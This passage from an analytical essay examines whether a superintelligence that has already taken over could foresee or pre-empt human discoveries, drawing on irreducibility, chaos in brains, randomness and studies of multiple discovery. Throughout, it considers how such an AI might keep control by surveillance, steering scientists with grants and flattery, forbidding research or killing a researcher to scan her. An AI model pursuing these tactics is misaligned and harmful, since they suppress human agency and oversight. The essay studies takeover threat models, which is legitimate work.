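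However, coarse-graining these 240 rules doesn't necessarily make them predictable. One coarse-graining of rule 110 merges just two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, and the resulting rule is as complex as the original. Another makes rule 110 completely predictable, but in a way that Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only when its block is 01010, every coarse cell is white after the first step. This was the only case among the 256 rules in which they could prove that coarse-graining had turned an irreducible rule into a reducible one. Rule 146 is a more useful example, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

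Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better case outside the 256 rules. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed a universal automaton with 14 colours, leaving part of its rule table open. One way of filling in the rest let Israeli and Goldenfeld reduce the automaton to four colours. The coarse version shows the positions of three kinds of persistent structure and correctly predicts that they will not move, but it leaves out more complicated activity. So at least one provably universal system has large-scale features that are easy to predict and not entirely trivial.

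In the comments on the LessWrong post *computational irreducibility challenges the simulation*, a reader objects that the vast majority of physical phenomena are highly reducible. The author replies that he counts a process as reducible only if no information is lost, and by that standard rule 146 has not been reduced at all. An incumbent could use the reader's looser standard whenever a rough prediction was enough for its purpose.

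### The same steps at a higher speed

Irreducibility limits how many steps an observer can skip, but not how quickly the observer can carry them out. Suppose a group of researchers needs two years of thinking to arrive at a new design. A simulation of them running a thousand times faster would reach it in about 17.5 hours. It would go through every thought the researchers were going to have and still finish almost two years ahead of them. The thousandfold speedup is an assumption, but chips already switch far faster than neurons fire.

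*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) divides what a perfect predictor needs into laws, data and computation. A faster computer supplies only the computation. A simulation of two years of human research would also need the researchers' starting state, every input that reaches them during that time, and the results of any physical experiments they perform.

The starting state is the most doubtful of these requirements. The incumbent would need a very detailed record of particular people's brains, and small errors in it might grow. The inputs are also a problem, because most of them do not exist yet. The incumbent could read the group's past correspondence, but it would have to simulate whatever will influence the group next year, including colleagues, accidents, news and the incumbent's own decisions. It could avoid some of this by controlling what the researchers read and whom they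 meet, but if it had that much control, it could forbid the research instead. Pure mathematics does not require experimental results, but in other fields the incumbent might have to wait for the experiments.

Building a newcomer would also take a lot of computing, where the incumbent's speed advantage may be much smaller. If a group trains a model on its own chips for three months, and the incumbent's chips are twice as fast, the incumbent needs six weeks to reproduce the run with the same number of chips. More chips would shorten this only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. If the only way to learn exactly what the trained model will be like is to train it, the incumbent has to build the newcomer in order to predict it, much as MacIntyre's forecaster had to invent the wheel in order to predict its invention.

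Without a shortcut, prediction would also take a lot of computation. An incumbent that wanted to predict in full detail what ten thousand groups would do would have to run ten thousand simulations. It would probably simulate only the groups that already looked dangerous, and it would need a method that takes less computation, such as prediction in outline, to choose them.

### Wolfram on AI

In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram compares current large language models with people. Both can quickly do tasks such as telling a cat from a dog, but neither can run code unaided, so the models have to call on outside software. He recommends his own company's Wolfram Language. A more capable model could presumably carry out longer calculations without help. But if there really is no shortcut to the millionth row of rule 110, even a more intelligent model would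 have to compute the intermediate steps.

Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026) describes science as a bridge between the many things that happen in the world and the "thin set of things" that human minds can understand. If this is right, an incumbent superintelligence may be harder to blindside, because human researchers would mostly discover things simple enough for humans to grasp, and the superintelligence could concentrate its search on those. But researchers can also make useful things that they do not understand, and present AI models are partly an example.

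In November 2024 Wolfram debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The programme's summary, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (MLST, 2024), describes Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because its goals may diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener's blog post, reports that Wolfram brought up irreducibility throughout the conversation. Wolfram also said that he had long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter than he is too.

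Yudkowsky was apparently impatient with this approach. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* recalls him saying roughly that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire. The commenter thinks, but is not sure, that Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on whether AI systems are subject to irreducibility.

The commenter seems to be right. A process without a shortcut is as much of an obstacle to humans as to an AI, so irreducibility does not narrow the gap between them. An AI could also defeat people whose thoughts it could not predict. Irreducibility matters more for the later question of whether an AI that had already won could still be surprised. To predict a human discovery in detail, it might have to do work equivalent to the researchers' own, and it would need the right starting data. Irreducibility is much less of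 an obstacle to predicting one in outline.

Even so, the cellular automata suggest one way a coarse prediction could fail. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept a coarse description only if the details it ignores can never change the large-scale pattern. They could verify this for rule 146, but nobody can for human society. An idea in one researcher's head is a very fine detail, but it will change the large-scale pattern if it leads to a newcomer that can challenge the incumbent.

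## Chaos, missing data and deliberate randomness in predicting researchers

An incumbent that cannot work out a discovery might try to foresee it by modelling the people who will make it. Such a model has to start from measurements of those people, which contain errors. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a perfect model on an unlimited computer gives useful forecasts only for a limited time.

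### The prediction horizon

How long a forecast lasts depends on the error in the first measurement, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and the rate λ at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the initial error has grown by a factor of about e^(λ*t*). It reaches the tolerance at the prediction horizon *T*:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors grow tenfold a day, so λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per day. If the starting error is one millionth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts six days. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds only six days.

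| Initial error as a fraction of the tolerance | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 3 days |
| One millionth | 6 days |
| One million-millionth | 12 days |

If errors grew by a fixed amount each day instead of multiplying, the same improvement in measurement would extend a six-day forecast to more than 16,000 years. Heninger and Johnson, who investigated chaos for the research organisation AI Impacts, describe the returns to better measurement in a chaotic system as logarithmic.

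In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. At that rate, a player who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely, to the size of an atom, lets the player predict about nine more.

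The formula may even overestimate how far ahead some systems can be predicted. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) describes simulations in which tiny disturbances to the atmosphere spread to the largest planetary scales after about two weeks. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) discusses the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's claim that there is a fixed horizon which no reduction in the initial error can extend. This could happen if errors grow faster at smaller scales. For instance, if the first tenfold improvement in measurement added a day to the forecast, the second half a day, the third a quarter of a day and so on, all possible improvements together would add less than two days.

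### Chaos in neurons and brains

Whether any of this applies to a researcher depends on how errors grow in a brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, starting with single cells. Hodgkin and Huxley experimented on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre, and derived equations for the voltage across its membrane. The equations can produce steady, periodic or chaotic behaviour, and the experiments showed similar behaviour, though some of the electrical and chemical stimulation was unlike anything that happens in a living squid. Other experimenters found signs of chaos in single neurons of sea slugs and spiny lobsters.

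Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In one experiment on coupled neurons from guinea pigs, the uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Measuring that state a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by about twenty doublings, or a tenth to a fifth of a second. In other experiments, neurons that were chaotic by themselves stopped being chaotic once connected in a network.

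Neurons in sensory systems switch readily between periodic and chaotic behaviour. When experimenters flash a light at a salamander or human retina fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, it repeats its response only every second flash, and above twelve, only every fourth. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

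The evidence for chaos in whole brains is much weaker. Scientists often study them by electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode on the skull picks up the activity of millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether normal EEG recordings show chaos or just noise, but recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes from this evidence that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original's behaviour within about a second. The guinea pig figure would justify this, since an error that doubles every 10 milliseconds grows by a factor of 10³⁰ in one second. The seizure figure would not quite justify it, because a copy accurate to one part in a million would keep matching the original for six to ten seconds.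 Neither figure comes from a healthy person thinking about an experiment.

Whether the forecast horizon is one second or ten makes little difference for predicting research. If errors double every half second, a forecast one day ahead requires an initial measurement accurate to about one part in 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰, far beyond what any improvement in instruments would achieve.

However, this calculation assumes that chaos affects the behaviour in question. Heninger and Johnson leave open how much of human behaviour it affects, whether the brain is mostly chaotic, and whether chaos amplifies uncertainty all the way from atoms to actions. The fine disturbances might average out at some intermediate scale. Computers are designed to have such a scale, since a bit stays at 0 or 1 however its atoms jiggle. AI Impacts doubts that brains have an equivalent, because neurons have complicated internal dynamics.

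Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos does something useful, since otherwise evolution would probably have removed more of it. *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, reports that two of the institute's neuroscientists found by computational analysis that chaotic dynamics could help brains calculate probabilities. This supports the idea that chaos has a function, but it does not measure how far ahead anyone could predict a person.

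### Statistics and steering

People are predictable in some ways. A battery chemist, for example, will probably still be working on batteries next month. AI Impacts gives several reasons why this is compatible with chaos in the brain. The parts of the brain that matter for a given habit may not be chaotic, or the chaos may have stable statistics. People also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works fairly well because their brains are alike. A superintelligence built quite differently might have to predict people by other means.

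Heninger and Johnson accept that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system after losing track of its exact state. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, but one can still predict from the averages that July will be warmer than January. By analogy, an incumbent might forecast what a laboratory will do better from its past projects than from a simulation of its members' neurons. Tests of how well present AI systems forecast scientific results also do not involve simulating researchers' neurons.

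Statistical predictions of a chaotic system can fail too. The pattern of its motion may drift unpredictably, or the system may have several patterns and settle into one depending on how it starts. A laboratory that has published steady improvements for twenty years might abandon its whole approach after a single odd result, and an incumbent that relied on that record would miss the change it needed to predict.

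In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson, one commenter argues that chaos can't be essential to what makes humans capable. Brains reliably do improbable things, such as getting people to the moon, so they must use methods that pick up regularities in the world. Any predictable, useful effect of chaos could also come from a random number generator. The commenter was discussing whether engineers could build human-level AI, but the argument also applies to foresight. If it is right, an incumbent could simulate researchers similar to the ones it fears, using random numbers in place of the chaos it cannot measure, and see what they tend to invent. Many simulated groups might arrive at the same design because the problem had only one good solution. The incumbent would then know what to expect, but not which real group would get there or when.

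Another commenter points out that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push has large effects. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which becomes predictable and stays upright when vibrated fast enough. AI Impacts agrees that one can sometimes control an unpredictable system, but only by correcting it before errors grow too large, and with inputs of the same kind as the disturbances. An incumbent could supply the corrections if the disturbances come from conversations and news, but if they come from the jostling of molecules inside a brain, the corrections would have to be molecular too.

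According to one reply in the LessWrong discussion, a controller can steer a chaotic system only while in contact with it, so a retreat into nature might be enough to clear a person's mind of an AI's influence. An incumbent AI could perhaps keep most scientists on harmless subjects with grants and flattery, without modeling their neurons, so the researchers most likely to blindside it are those who have cut themselves off.

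### Probabilities and choices

If the incumbent has to settle for statistical predictions, it matters how reliable they are. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, distinguishes unpredictable events that have reliable probabilities from those that don't. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability that it will decay in the next hour. Aaronson counts the atom as predictable in his sense because such probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. He thinks the weather is arguably predictable in this sense too, despite chaos. A system has what he calls Knightian freedom only if no outside observer could give reliable probabilities for what it will do. The name comes from Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term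 for uncertainty without reliable probabilities.

Trustworthy odds would help an incumbent a great deal. If it knew that each of 500 groups had a 2 per cent chance of trying a dangerous design this year, it would expect about ten attempts and could prepare for them. If it could not tell whether the chance was 2 per cent or 20 per cent, it would have to prepare for a hundred attempts or risk being overwhelmed.

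Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether people have Knightian freedom. He sets aside limits on computing power, reasoning that an observer needs only slightly more computing power than the person observed. But the observer might be physically unable to gather the necessary information. A faster computer helps against computational irreducibility, but it can't supply missing information.

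It is difficult to measure a living brain finely enough to predict its decisions without destroying or changing it. Aaronson quotes a 1932 lecture in which the physicist Niels Bohr said that we would doubtless kill an animal if we tried to trace the role of single atoms in its vital functions. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics also rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, which would matter if tiny quantum events inside neurons could change a decision. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain computes and stores information classically at larger scales, but he does not rule out that it amplifies such events. He says he is sceptical of the theory of freedom that he builds on this possibility.

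Bohr's argument about the animal matters less if the incumbent wants only odds, because estimating them may not require atomic detail. The incumbent might also be willing to kill a researcher to scan her. She would then make no discoveries herself, but a working simulation of her might show what her surviving colleagues were likely to find. It is unclear how much detail such a simulation would need. AI Impacts notes that scientists have known all the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but that as of 2023 nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. It attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

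Experiments in predicting human choices have had modest results so far. Aaronson describes one in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Aaronson also wrote a program that asked users to type any sequence of the letters G and H and tried to guess each letter from patterns in the previous ones. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. These results suggest that people who try to be unpredictable by willpower alone will not do it very well. They do not show that typing patterns are a better guide than brain scans, because the two tasks are different.

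### Missing data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument that intelligence is only part of what prediction needs. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI could rapidly make itself superintelligent. Benthall represents a predictor by Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after the predictor has seen data *D*:

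P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

A system can improve its predictions by calculating the posterior probability more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior probability P(*H*), or obtaining better data. Its calculations can at best be exact, and its hardware limits their speed. Benthall holds that it cannot intelligently improve its prior, because by definition the prior contains whatever the system has not learned from data. Data have no such limit, but the system has to collect them.

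Suppose an incumbent considers it equally likely that a team is building a harmless chip or a dangerous one, then learns that the team has bought a furnace. If both chips require the same furnace, the probability that the chip is dangerous is still one half, however intelligent the incumbent is. If a team building the dangerous chip is nine times as likely to buy the furnace, the probability rises to 90 per cent. To tell the two cases apart, the incumbent has to find some fact that would differ between them.

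Benthall concludes that worry about an AI takeover is misplaced. That does not follow for an AI that has already taken over, since it can build more computers and put sensors wherever it likes. It would also get more out of existing data than human analysts do, because their reasoning is far from perfect. Benthall's argument is strongest for researchers who write on paper, meet in person and buy only what everybody else buys, because they would leave little data for even a perfect reasoner to use.

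### Past decisions and future discoveries

Nate Soares, whose case for why an AI might destroy humanity opened this discussion, is far more confident about what a superintelligence could learn about people. He considers an AI whose human makers hope it will reward them for releasing it, perhaps with a single star system. They claim they released it because they could tell it would keep its side of the bargain. Soares thinks they were probably just guessing, in which case the AI gains nothing by rewarding them.

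A star system is roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so the AI might give one up if there were even that small a chance that its makers had understood it. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could become confident enough to rule this out. He compares the evidence required to about 75 independent coin tosses, though 80 is closer, since 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. If the AI found 80 independent facts, each twice as likely if its makers had been guessing than if they had understood it, the odds that they had understood it would fall by a factor of about 10²⁴.

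Eighty facts about the same few people may not be independent. A single mistaken assumption or forged record could affect all of them, and the AI would have to be sure to one part in 10²⁴ that this had not happened. Even if Soares is right, his example concerns a decision that the humans have already made, and that decision left evidence. The AI can look up which parts of its code they inspected, read their messages and perhaps scan their brains, and it may find that they never looked at the part that mattered.

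A discovery that nobody has made yet leaves no such traces. The researchers' habits, equipment and current beliefs may be equally compatible with several different discoveries. The incumbent can't collect more evidence about next year's decisive experiment the way it can about last year's. Soares's confidence would become relevant again as soon as the researchers had their idea, even if they told nobody, because the incumbent would then be trying to detect an existing discovery, which their notes and behaviour would begin to reflect.

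### Choosing a direction by dice

Researchers who know they are bad at being random can use a randomising device. Suppose a team lists 1,000 promising research directions, numbers them from 000 to 999 and rolls three ten-sided dice, one for each digit. Before the roll, any direction an incumbent predicts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. Neither greater intelligence nor complete knowledge of the team's brains would improve those odds, because the roll will determine the choice.

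The dice have to be fair, and the incumbent must not see how they land. A commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that a robot with a high-speed camera can predict a coin toss that looks random to a person. A camera in the team's room could presumably do the same for dice, but the incumbent would learn the result only a moment before they landed. A random number program would be riskier, since an incumbent that knew its starting value could reproduce every number. Aaronson describes a more trustworthy source that generates random bits by measuring entangled quantum particles. If the bits pass certain statistical tests, they must be nearly perfectly random, barring a conspiracy in nature. Ten such bits are enough to choose among 1,000 directions.

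However, the incumbent could watch all 1,000 directions instead of guessing. If watching one takes a millionth of its resources, watching all of them takes a thousandth. Choosing at random helps the team only if the incumbent lacks the resources to watch every direction. An incumbent able to watch only 100 would have a one-in-ten chance of catching a team that chose at random, but by watching the 100 most attractive directions, it might nearly always catch a team that followed its own judgement. The drawback of choosing at random is that the team usually works on something other than its best idea.

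Repeated rolls make it harder to prepare for every outcome. If each roll chooses among 1,000 options, three rolls select one of a billion paths. An incumbent that could prepare for 1,000 possibilities might not be able to prepare for a billion. It would not need to prepare for them all if it could see the result of each roll, or if most of the paths led to nothing dangerous.

The team also cannot use dice to pick a direction that is missing from its list. As with the choices of Scriven's avoider, the incumbent cannot predict which option the team will take, but the resulting discovery will not be new to the incumbent if it has already made the same one.

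## Whether an incumbent could invent everything first

An incumbent superintelligence would not need to forecast human discoveries if it had already made them all. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention in detail amounts to already having it, which suggests that an incumbent would have to invent things itself to foresee them in detail. It could try to check every possible design, or search so well that humans almost never find anything it lacks.

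### The number of possible designs

Most kinds of invention have too many possible designs to check them all. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, and living things build nearly all of theirs from 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids therefore has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰ in all, and each had tested a trillion sequences a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than one in every 10²⁰ sequences.

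Drugs are usually much smaller molecules, but there are still too many candidates to check. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules. Chemists also often quote 10⁶⁰, and the estimates differ because they allow different sizes and structures. A computer that assessed a million billion molecules a second would need about 32 billion years to get through even the smaller number.

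A newcomer would consist partly of software, and there are even more possible programs. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible files of 1,000 bytes. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but an incumbent that relied on enumeration would have to examine those too.

### Searching without checking everything

Humans cannot enumerate these possibilities either, but they have still found useful drugs and programs, because the result of one test usually helps them choose the next. If each of the 100 positions in a protein contributed separately to how well it worked, a chemist could start with any sequence, try the 19 alternatives at each position, and find the best of the 10¹³⁰ sequences in 1,900 tests.

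Real proteins are harder, because a change at one position can alter the effect of a change at another. The more such interactions there are, the more often a search gets stuck at a design that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. A searcher can partly overcome this by learning from earlier cases. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had determined by laborious traditional methods such as X-ray crystallography, and it does not try every way a chain could fold.

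A theorem by David Wolpert, whose work on prediction came up earlier, and William Macready may seem to rule out any general skill at searching. Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns a set of candidates and an unknown function *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm tests one candidate at a time, sees only the scores so far, and never tests the same candidate twice. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives the theorem as:

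Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are any two algorithms, *d* is the list of scores seen after *m* tests, and each sum runs over every possible function *f*. A superintelligence's search, averaged over all these functions, would do no better than picking candidates at random.

The theorem is easier to see with three drawers, each of which is empty or holds a coin. There are eight possible arrangements. Ann opens drawers 1 and 2, while Ben opens drawers 1 and 3. Each finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. If drawers 1 and 3 always have the same contents, only four arrangements are possible. Ann finds a coin in three of them, but Ben finds one in only two, because drawer 3 repeats drawer 1. One way of searching can therefore be better than another when the world has some structure.

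Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems. If the set contains one function, it must also contain every function that gives the same scores to the candidates in a different order, and all the functions must be equally likely. In chemistry, this would mean that testing one molecule gave no hint about a nearly identical one. They consider practical problems unlikely to satisfy the condition. One argument for this view is that almost no randomly chosen set of functions satisfies it. McDermott replies that the problems people care about are not a random selection, but he still thinks researchers can ignore the no-free-lunch theorem in many common situations.

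Experiments also give more direct evidence of structure. If a short computer program can reproduce a set of data, the data contain patterns that a learner could use. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, greatly compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also trained neural networks designed for images on tables about airline delays and clicks on web pages. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, which suggests that quite different subjects share some structure.

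In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he never meant to claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world, but warns that knowing they aren't doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it is used on, and if it beats another algorithm on some problems, it must do worse on others. Human methods would therefore beat a superintelligence's on some problems. But these may all be problems that nobody has any reason to solve, so the theorem gives little reason to think human inventors could outdo a superintelligence in practice.

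### How complete the incumbent's knowledge would have to be

An incumbent that searches well without checking everything will still miss some ideas. Suppose that it already holds a share *c* of the useful ideas humans might reach, and that humans make *k* finds, each drawn independently and at random from those ideas. The chance that the incumbent already holds all of them is *c*ᵏ. The chance that at least one is new to it is therefore:

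1 − *c*ᵏ

| Share of ideas the incumbent holds | 100 human finds | 1,000 human finds | 10,000 human finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An incumbent that had 99 per cent of the ideas would probably lack at least one of the next 100 that humans found. At 99.99 per cent, it would be fairly safe for 100 discoveries, but not for 10,000. If humans do ten times as much research, the incumbent has to cut the share of ideas it lacks to a tenth to stay as safe.

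These percentages are the chances of a new idea, not of a harmful one. In an estimate of the danger, *c* and *k* should cover only harmful ideas, which might reduce 10,000 finds to a handful.

The incumbent would also have trouble estimating *c*, since it cannot count the ideas it has not had. It could compare human discoveries with its own records to see how many are new. If it had already made all of the last 300, it could be 95 per cent confident that *c* was at least 99 per cent. To be equally confident that *c* was at least 99.99 per cent, it would need to have already made all of the last 30,000 or so. It would therefore have to let humans do a great deal of research to learn that their research was safe, and the sample would leave out any discoveries they kept secret.

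The result also depends on whether humans tend to find the same ideas as the incumbent. Suppose 90 per cent of ideas are easy and 10 per cent are hard. The incumbent holds all the easy ones and 90 per cent of the hard ones, so *c* is 99 per cent overall. If 99 per cent of the ideas humans find are easy, only one find in 1,000 will be new to the incumbent, and the chance of at least one surprise in 100 finds falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If human methods suit the hard ideas, so that half of the ideas humans find are hard, the chance rises to over 99 per cent.

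Human discoveries may also resemble one another. Suppose all 100 come from the same field, and the incumbent has a 99 per cent chance of having mastered it and a 1 per cent chance of having overlooked it entirely. The chance of any surprise is then only 1 per cent, but in that case all 100 discoveries will be new to the incumbent. Trained systems can have blind spots of this kind, and people who find one may be able to exploit it repeatedly.

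### Whether different people make the same discoveries

The best historical evidence on how much searches overlap comes from discoveries that several people made independently. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The technology writer Kelly (2010) quotes their examples of the steamboat, which had five claimed inventors, and the electric railway, which had at least six. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed. They thought that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know those preconditions in advance.

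Robert Merton, another sociologist, took a similar view and collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. In his paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he says that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators study a problem. Sometimes investigators in different cultures make the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) mentions the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used to add up powers of whole numbers, which appeared in Japan and Europe at about the same time.

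If ideas tend to appear once the knowledge they depend on exists, an incumbent that knows everything humans know should usually have them too, and probably sooner. But a list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being anticipated over the course of a project was about 2.5 per cent. A later study of structural biology found that separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of patents.

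Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an idea might go unpublished if its discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing an ordinary discovery in any year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent.

The figures for important discoveries are higher. Clancy reports that papers on proteins that several teams had worked on received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. He suggests that the annual chance of duplication might be 10 per cent for an important idea, which would leave a 12 per cent chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) counts 64 of 80 papers from a set of Nobel Prize-winning work as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers,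 but the other 34, over 40 per cent of the 80, had independent counterparts.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched a database of more than 40 million articles for discoveries made independently more than once. They looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later papers cited the new work instead of the old. For example, Church and Turing both reformulated Gödel's incompleteness results, and Turing's version became dominant. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. That seems too strong, because two papers that displace the same work may contain different ideas, and the database cannot include discoveries that nobody made.

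They also found that the number of discoverers per idea does not follow the Poisson distribution that earlier researchers had expected. That distribution would apply if every idea had the same small chance of occurring to each of many people. With an average of one discoverer per idea, 37 per cent of ideas would have no discoverer, 37 per cent would have one, and 26 per cent would have more than one. In fact, a few ideas have far more discoverers than this distribution predicts. This fits Clancy's view that people concentrate on the ideas they expect to be important. He thinks the ideas most likely to remain undiscovered are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect.

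Some discoveries do seem to have depended on a particular person or group. Pappus stated theorems relating volumes and surface areas to centres of mass around AD 300, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* describes their rediscovery in the early seventeenth century as independent. During the Cold War, Kolmogorov and his student Arnold established areas of mathematics in Moscow that Americans worked on far less. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might have been able to help. He eventually learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* suggests that famous scientists, confined by established knowledge and habits, can miss discoveries that an unknown scientist sees.

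An incumbent might have the same weakness, but it could do far more research than any human community. Suppose the existing scientific community has a 3 per cent chance per year of reproducing a given idea. A hundred communities of the same size would have a 95 per cent chance of reproducing it within a year, by Clancy's method. An incumbent with the capacity of a hundred such communities might therefore already have most ideas that humans are about to find, even the unimportant ones. This assumes that it spreads its effort over problems much as humans do, since extra capacity does not help with a problem it ignores completely.

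The assumption that the incumbent would invent everything first may become less accurate the longer it is in power. Clancy describes a study of scientific communication during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less similar each year, although both sides had started from the same knowledge. Human science and the incumbent's science might diverge in the same way if humans kept their work private. The incumbent could prevent this by reading everything humans wrote, but it would then depend on surveillance as well as on having the ideas first.

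### Uses that nobody has listed

So far, the incumbent and the humans have drawn their ideas from the same fixed set. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli deny that such a set exists, arguing that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman and Roli hold that the number of uses is indefinite, that the uses have no natural order, and that nobody can deduce new uses from old ones. They conclude that no algorithm can list all the uses, and that new possibilities keep appearing as organisms and inventors exploit existing ones. If they are right, the share *c* has no fixed meaning, because there is no definite total for it to be a share of.

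One reply is that a list exists in a trivial sense. A page can be filled with letters in only finitely many ways, so a list of all possible pages would contain every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe on one page. Almost every entry would be nonsense, so the list would be as useless as a list of all possible proteins. Kauffman and Roli could answer that a page has no fixed meaning until people have the concepts to read it. Even so, the practical difficulty is telling good candidates from bad ones, and a superintelligence might be much better at that than humans.

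Human inventors have no complete list of uses either, and they find new ones by noticing what an object could do in a particular situation. Kauffman and Roli doubt that algorithms can do this as organisms do. Even if they are right about present systems, a superintelligence would presumably be better than humans at finding new uses. It would also need to find only the uses that could harm it. It could start with the things it depends on, such as electricity, chips and communications, and consider what might damage them. But Kauffman and Roli's argument implies that it could never be sure it had finished, because the ways of damaging a power station are also uses of things and so can't be fully listed.

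### Bets against the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that humans can make discoveries in a way that data-driven AI cannot. AI systems predict from past data, whereas people can form a theory that goes against the available data and then look for new evidence to support it. Their main example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900, there were good reasons to doubt that a powered machine heavier than air could carry a person, and prominent scientists did. A system trained on the writings of the time would probably have advised against trying. The Wrights believed it was possible, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each part until they flew in December 1903.

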